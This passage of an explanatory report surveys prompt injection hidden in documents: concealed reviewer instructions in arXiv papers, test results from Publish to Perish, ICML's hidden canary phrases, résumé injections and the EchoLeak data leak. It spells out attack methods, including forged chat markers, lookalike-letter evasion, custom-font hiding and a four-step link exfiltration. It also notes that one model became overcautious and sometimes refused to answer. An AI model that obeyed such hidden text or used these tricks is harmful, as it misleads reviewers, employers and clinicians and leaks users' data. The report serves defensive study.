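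The outline would produce the most convincing review, because it lists trivial faults as well as strengths. Many of the other instructions were identical or nearly identical, so Lin suspects that authors copied them from one another. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*, the practice may have begun with a social media post by an Nvidia researcher in November 2024. The magazine also cites a separate count by *Nature*, which found 18 papers with authors from 44 institutions in 11 countries. *Nature* probably found more institutions than the other count because it included every author's institution, not only the lead author's.

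These counts are minimums. A search for known phrases misses instructions worded differently, and authors can remove the text before posting a paper publicly. Conferences also keep most submissions private. Lin found no cases on four other preprint sites, including the medical site medRxiv, but the same limits apply there.

ArXiv holds more than 2.9 million papers, so 18 is about six in a million. That rate is a poor measure of how common the practice is, because most of those papers date from before anyone reviewed with a language model. A more thorough search is feasible, since Pennekamp, Lohmöller and colleagues (2026) analysed the source files of all 2.7 million arXiv papers that have them. But they were looking for material that doesn't appear in the finished PDF, such as authors' comments to one another. An instruction to a reviewer's model has to reach the PDF, so finding it would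 require a search for white or tiny text.

### How authors and conferences responded

One author, an associate professor at KAIST in South Korea, told Nikkei Asia that the hidden text was inappropriate and that the paper would be withdrawn from a conference. Another, a professor at Waseda University in Japan, defended the hidden text as a check on lazy reviewers who break the rules by using AI.

Lin rejects this defence because a real trap would not need to help the author. It could, for instance, ask for a review of a different paper. *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (Blog of the APA, 2025) put this point to an author who had hidden a prompt. The author had not thought of using a neutral instruction, but said they would in hindsight, partly because it might avoid the risk of rejection.

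The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) banned its 2025 reviewers from writing reviews with language models. In *Publication Ethics*, the organisers still call it misconduct to hide a prompt that asks for a favourable review. They compare it to offering a bribe to a reviewer who isn't allowed to take one. They found such prompts in a handful of accepted papers but didn't revoke their acceptance, because the conference was about a week away and the authors had probably booked their travel. They reported the authors to ICML's board and oversight committee.

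None of this evidence shows that a hidden instruction ever changed a decision. That would require a reviewer to give the paper to a model, the model to follow the instruction, and the reviewer to use the output. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) points out that Lin's survey did not test whether the instructions worked.

### Publish to Perish

Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025), in *Publish to Perish*, tested hidden text on products that a reviewer might use. They added white text in a tiny font to 26 papers rejected by ICLR, another machine-learning conference. To make the test realistic, they asked researchers how they would request a review from a model, and used the four prompts they received. They uploaded the papers by hand, as a reviewer would, and ran each prompt ten times on each paper with GPT-4o. This gave 1,040 reviews for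 each hidden text.

The hidden texts had three goals. Two texts were written to get a favourable review. Two others were written to reveal the use of a model by marking the review, either with Cyrillic letters in place of identical-looking ones or with a mention of an irrelevant theorem. The last was meant to prevent a review altogether by imitating a message from a user in a mental health crisis, so that the model would offer support instead.

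| Hidden text | GPT-4o, 26 papers | o3, 2 papers | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (average rating out of 10) | 7.9 | 6.4 | 7.2 |
| Asks for the highest scores | 9.8 | 9.4 | 7.8 |
| Gives the model the role of a favourable reviewer | 9.0 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Asks for Cyrillic letters | 78% | 100% | 63% |
| Asks for the theorem | 35% | 99% | 49% |
| Prevents a review | 100% | 100% | 35% |

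The first three rows show ratings and the others show how often the attack succeeded. The columns aren't fully comparable, because o3 and Gemini read only two of the papers.

Upload limits allowed Collu and colleagues to test only one attack on Claude Sonnet 4, the one that prevents a review. They tried dozens of variants without success, then wrote a new text based on a published system prompt for an earlier Claude model. The new text succeeded in all 40 attempts, but this 100% success rate excludes the failed variants.

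Much of the effect came from forged markers. Chat products use special markers to separate the user's request from other text, and Collu and colleagues put a forged marker before each hidden text so that the text would look like part of the request. Removing the marker cut the success rate of the Cyrillic attack from 90% to 0% on one paper and from 95% to 5% on another. StruQ's filter removes such markers from documents, although an attacker might find a variant that it misses.

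The attack also succeeded more often when the hidden request for the theorem appeared on every page instead of only the first. On GPT-4o, its success rate rose from 5% to 80% for one paper and from 65% to 88% for the other.

The attack that prevents a review triggers the model's cautious behaviour so that it doesn't do what the user asked. Similar text in a hospital discharge note could make an assistant respond to a nonexistent crisis when a clinician asks about ibuprofen. The clinician would notice and read the note instead, but this could waste time in an emergency.

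### Whether the real instructions worked

Collu and colleagues also tested five of the instructions that Lin had found in real papers. These had no measurable effect on GPT-4o's ratings when hidden in two rejected papers. (The test also included a sixth instruction, from earlier research. The paper reports 240 reviews for the test, but the set-up it describes would give 480.) In an earlier trial, GPT-4o continued to list weaknesses despite a hidden instruction not to. Collu and colleagues suggest that the instructions failed because they contradicted the reviewer's request and had no markers.

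GPT-4o's ratings also had little room to rise, because even without an attack it gave almost 8 out of 10 to papers that human reviewers had rejected. This can't be the whole explanation, because the stronger texts raised the ratings to 9 or more.

A larger study found the opposite, according to the summary in *ChatGPT* (2025). It tested several models on 1,000 ICLR papers, and simple white text strongly pushed the models towards very positive ratings. That study converted each PDF to plain formatted text first, whereas Collu and colleagues uploaded the PDF itself. The models and review prompts also differed, so the cause of the disagreement isn't clear. Lin found that hidden prompts made no difference when the user explicitly asked for criticism. The same hidden prompt may therefore work with only some reviewers, and nobody knows which review prompts the real reviewers of those 18 papers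 used, if they used a model at all.

Attackers could also get better results by refining the hidden text than by copying a sentence. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) describes an attack in which a second model rewrites the text after each review until the reviewed paper receives 10 out of 10.

### Finding hidden text

The simplest check is to search for suspicious words, which is how Lin found the 18 papers. Collu and colleagues evaded such a search by splitting words with hyphens or replacing letters with lookalikes. The success rate of their Cyrillic attack on GPT-4o fell only from 93% to 79%.

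Software could ignore white text, but an attacker could use very pale grey instead. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) hides instructions without pale text, using a custom font that draws the wrong shape for each character. A person sees an ordinary line about copyright, while software that extracts the text receives an instruction.

Lin recommends a check that should catch both tricks. The software extracts the text from the PDF, reads an image of the page with optical character recognition and compares the two results. Text that appears only in the extracted version is invisible to people. A hospital could run it on letters that arrive as PDFs. The check would have to tolerate small differences, because recognition software makes mistakes, and it might raise many false alarms on old scans whose stored text is full of errors.

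Giving the model only text recognised from an image of the document would remove invisible instructions without having to detect them. Collu and colleagues warn that this introduces reading errors and loses figures. They did not test this defence, but they tested ChatPDF, which extracts the text in its own way before passing it to a GPT model. The attacks still worked, except that the theorem was missing from one of six responses. Changing the extraction software therefore doesn't protect the model unless the new software discards text that people can't see.

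### Conferences that hide their own instructions

In 2026, ICML's organisers used hidden instructions themselves to detect reviewers who broke a ban on language models. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that one group of reviewers had agreed not to use the models at all, while another could use them for limited purposes. The organisers added hidden text to every submitted paper, telling a model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew each paper's two phrases at random from a list of 170,000, which allows about 14.4 billion pairs, so an honest reviewer would be very unlikely to use the right pair by chance. Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of even one false accusation among all the reviews under the ban at 0.0001, and a person checked every case.

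They found 795 reviews, by 506 reviewers, that broke the ban. Of these reviewers, 398 were reviewing in connection with papers of their own, and the conference rejected the 497 papers concerned, about 2% of all submissions. (The organisers had first linked all 506 reviewers to rejected papers and later corrected this.)

These are the best-documented cases of a hidden instruction steering a model in ordinary use. Users gave a model a document, received text that someone else had influenced, and passed it on without noticing the two phrases. This is a concern for any hospital that relies on clinicians to spot odd answers.

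We can't calculate a success rate from the 795 because nobody knows how many reviewers under the ban used a model. Some of those who did may have removed the phrases, since the method was public for almost the whole review period. In tests before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. Adding two harmless phrases doesn't conflict with the user's request, so the 80% figure doesn't measure how often hidden text would reverse a verdict or an answer about a drug.

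NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, hid instructions in its papers a few months later. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that one reviewer, Sören Auer, noticed the text after converting a PDF to a Word document. He blamed the authors and rejected their paper, but withdrew his objection when he found hidden prompts in a second one. Another reviewer found the same prompt in all four of her papers. If NeurIPS used the same phrases in every paper, and reviewers might write those phrases themselves, they are weaker evidence against a reviewer than ICML's random pairs. The organisers declined to discuss the details.

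Auer's mistake also matters for future surveys. A hidden instruction in a paper may now come from the conference rather than the authors, so researchers who count such instructions will have to check what the conference added.

### Hidden text in résumés

Some résumés contain instructions meant to influence models that compare them with an employer's requirements. Akdemir and Levy, who work at the job site Indeed, print 13 examples from résumés on the site in *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*, a 2025 workshop paper. Most tell the model to disregard its instructions and call the candidate excellent. All the cases they identified used small white type. They don't report how many résumés they searched, so the examples don't show how common the practice is. They also note that some candidates may not know about the text, because a tool used to prepare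 the résumé could have added it.

Akdemir and Levy then tested a system that checks a résumé against each of an employer's criteria and gives a label from 0 (no evidence) to 4. They wrote ten new injections with a language model's help and inserted each one three times in the middle of the résumé. They ran 1,200 experiments, testing each injection on five OpenAI models with 24 ways of arranging the prompt and the output. Each experiment covered 50 pairs of a job and a candidate, with 485 criteria in total.

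An attack succeeded if it lowered the share of 0 labels by a statistically significant amount:

| Model | Experiments in which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.8% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9.6% |
| o3-mini | 20.8% |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 48.7% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 52.1% |

These percentages are shares of experiments, not résumés, and the threshold for a successful attack is high. About a third of the criteria in the full dataset had a 0 label before any attack. If the same share applies to the 485 criteria, about 166 had a 0 label. If Akdemir and Levy corrected for all 1,200 comparisons, an attack counted as successful only if it reduced the share of 0 labels by about 11 percentage points. An attack could therefore have raised 50 of those 166 labels and still been recorded as a failure. The 100% robustness they report for some combinations means that no attack crossed this threshold, but some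 candidates may still have received wrong labels.

The most effective defence put the résumé in the user's message, inside tags that marked it as untrusted, with a warning immediately before and after it. The warning said that the candidate was trying to manipulate the evaluation, although the system hadn't checked this. With this defence, attacks succeeded in 4% of experiments, all of them on gpt-4.1-nano. Without warnings or tags, the rate was between 34% and 54%, depending on the arrangement.

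Akdemir and Levy told models that every document contained an attack, which seems likely to make them overcautious. They saw this effect only in o4-mini, which sometimes refused to answer, but they had not yet measured how their defences affected the overall quality of the labels. A hospital would need that measurement before using these defences, because a model that treats every discharge note as suspect might ignore a genuine instruction to stop a drug.

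The wording also made a large difference. A claim that the chief executive had already chosen the candidate succeeded in 46.7% of experiments. An order to ignore all instructions, the injection most similar to those in real résumés, succeeded in 16.7%. So the injections in Indeed résumés and arXiv papers were probably fairly weak. These are also fixed attacks.

### EchoLeak

Documents can also make an assistant reveal information. In January 2025, the security researchers Aim Labs told Microsoft about a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a company's emails and files. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reports that an attacker could extract data from the assistant's context by sending one email. Aim Labs named the attack EchoLeak and called it the first "zero-click" weakness of its kind, because the victim didn't have to click a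 link or take any other specific action.

Willison (2025) describes EchoLeak as an extension of an attack already known from a dozen products. The usual version works as follows:

1. The attacker's instructions reach the model in a document or message.
2. They make the model look up private data.
3. The model writes the data into the address of a link that leads to the attacker's server.
4. When the user clicks the link, the browser sends the address, and the data with it, to the attacker.

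EchoLeak worked without a click from the user. Willison argues more generally that any system is exposed if it has access to private data, reads text from strangers and can send data out. A developer can therefore protect the data by removing one of the three, for example by blocking links to unknown servers, even if the model still follows the instructions in the email.

Microsoft finished its fix in May 2025 and published an advisory in June. It rated the weakness critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. According to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025), there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it maliciously. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports Microsoft's stronger statement that attackers had not accessed sensitive user data.

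EchoLeak therefore shows that a widely used product was vulnerable, but not that anyone was harmed. The assurance that no one was harmed comes from the company responsible for the product, and outsiders can't check it. Unlike a wrong answer about ibuprofen, though, a data leak has to send something to a server, which may leave a record.

### Why the record is incomplete

Companies also publish tests of their own products, but they choose the attacks and the measure of success. Indeed's researchers measured labels that became too favourable and left general accuracy for later. Google published results for Gemini 2.5 with both the email tool and the calendar, but testing only email would have made the model look much safer. Outside competitions partly avoid this problem because the participants choose the attacks, though the organisers still choose the scenarios.

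Cases from real use have a different bias, towards the attacks that are easiest to find. Lin searched for stock phrases, and the job seekers on Indeed used phrases that were circulating online. ICML's organisers knew which words to look for in each review. None of these counts would include an author who wrote a new instruction and removed it before posting the paper.

None of these cases involves a patient's record, a contract or a maintenance manual. This is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because hospitals and companies keep these documents private, so nobody can search them as Lin searched arXiv. The incentives may also differ, since an author or a job seeker gains directly from a favourable answer, while few people gain from a wrong answer about someone else's medicine. But a supplier who wants an invoice paid, or a patient who wants a particular drug, has much the same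 incentive as the job seeker.

An attack on a patient might also go unrecognised after it had caused harm. If a patient bled after taking ibuprofen with warfarin, investigators would find a note saying that the patient had stopped taking warfarin, and an answer from the assistant that matched it. They would probably conclude that the note was a mistake. They would discover the attack only if they asked who had added the sentence and the hospital's system had kept a history of changes to the note.
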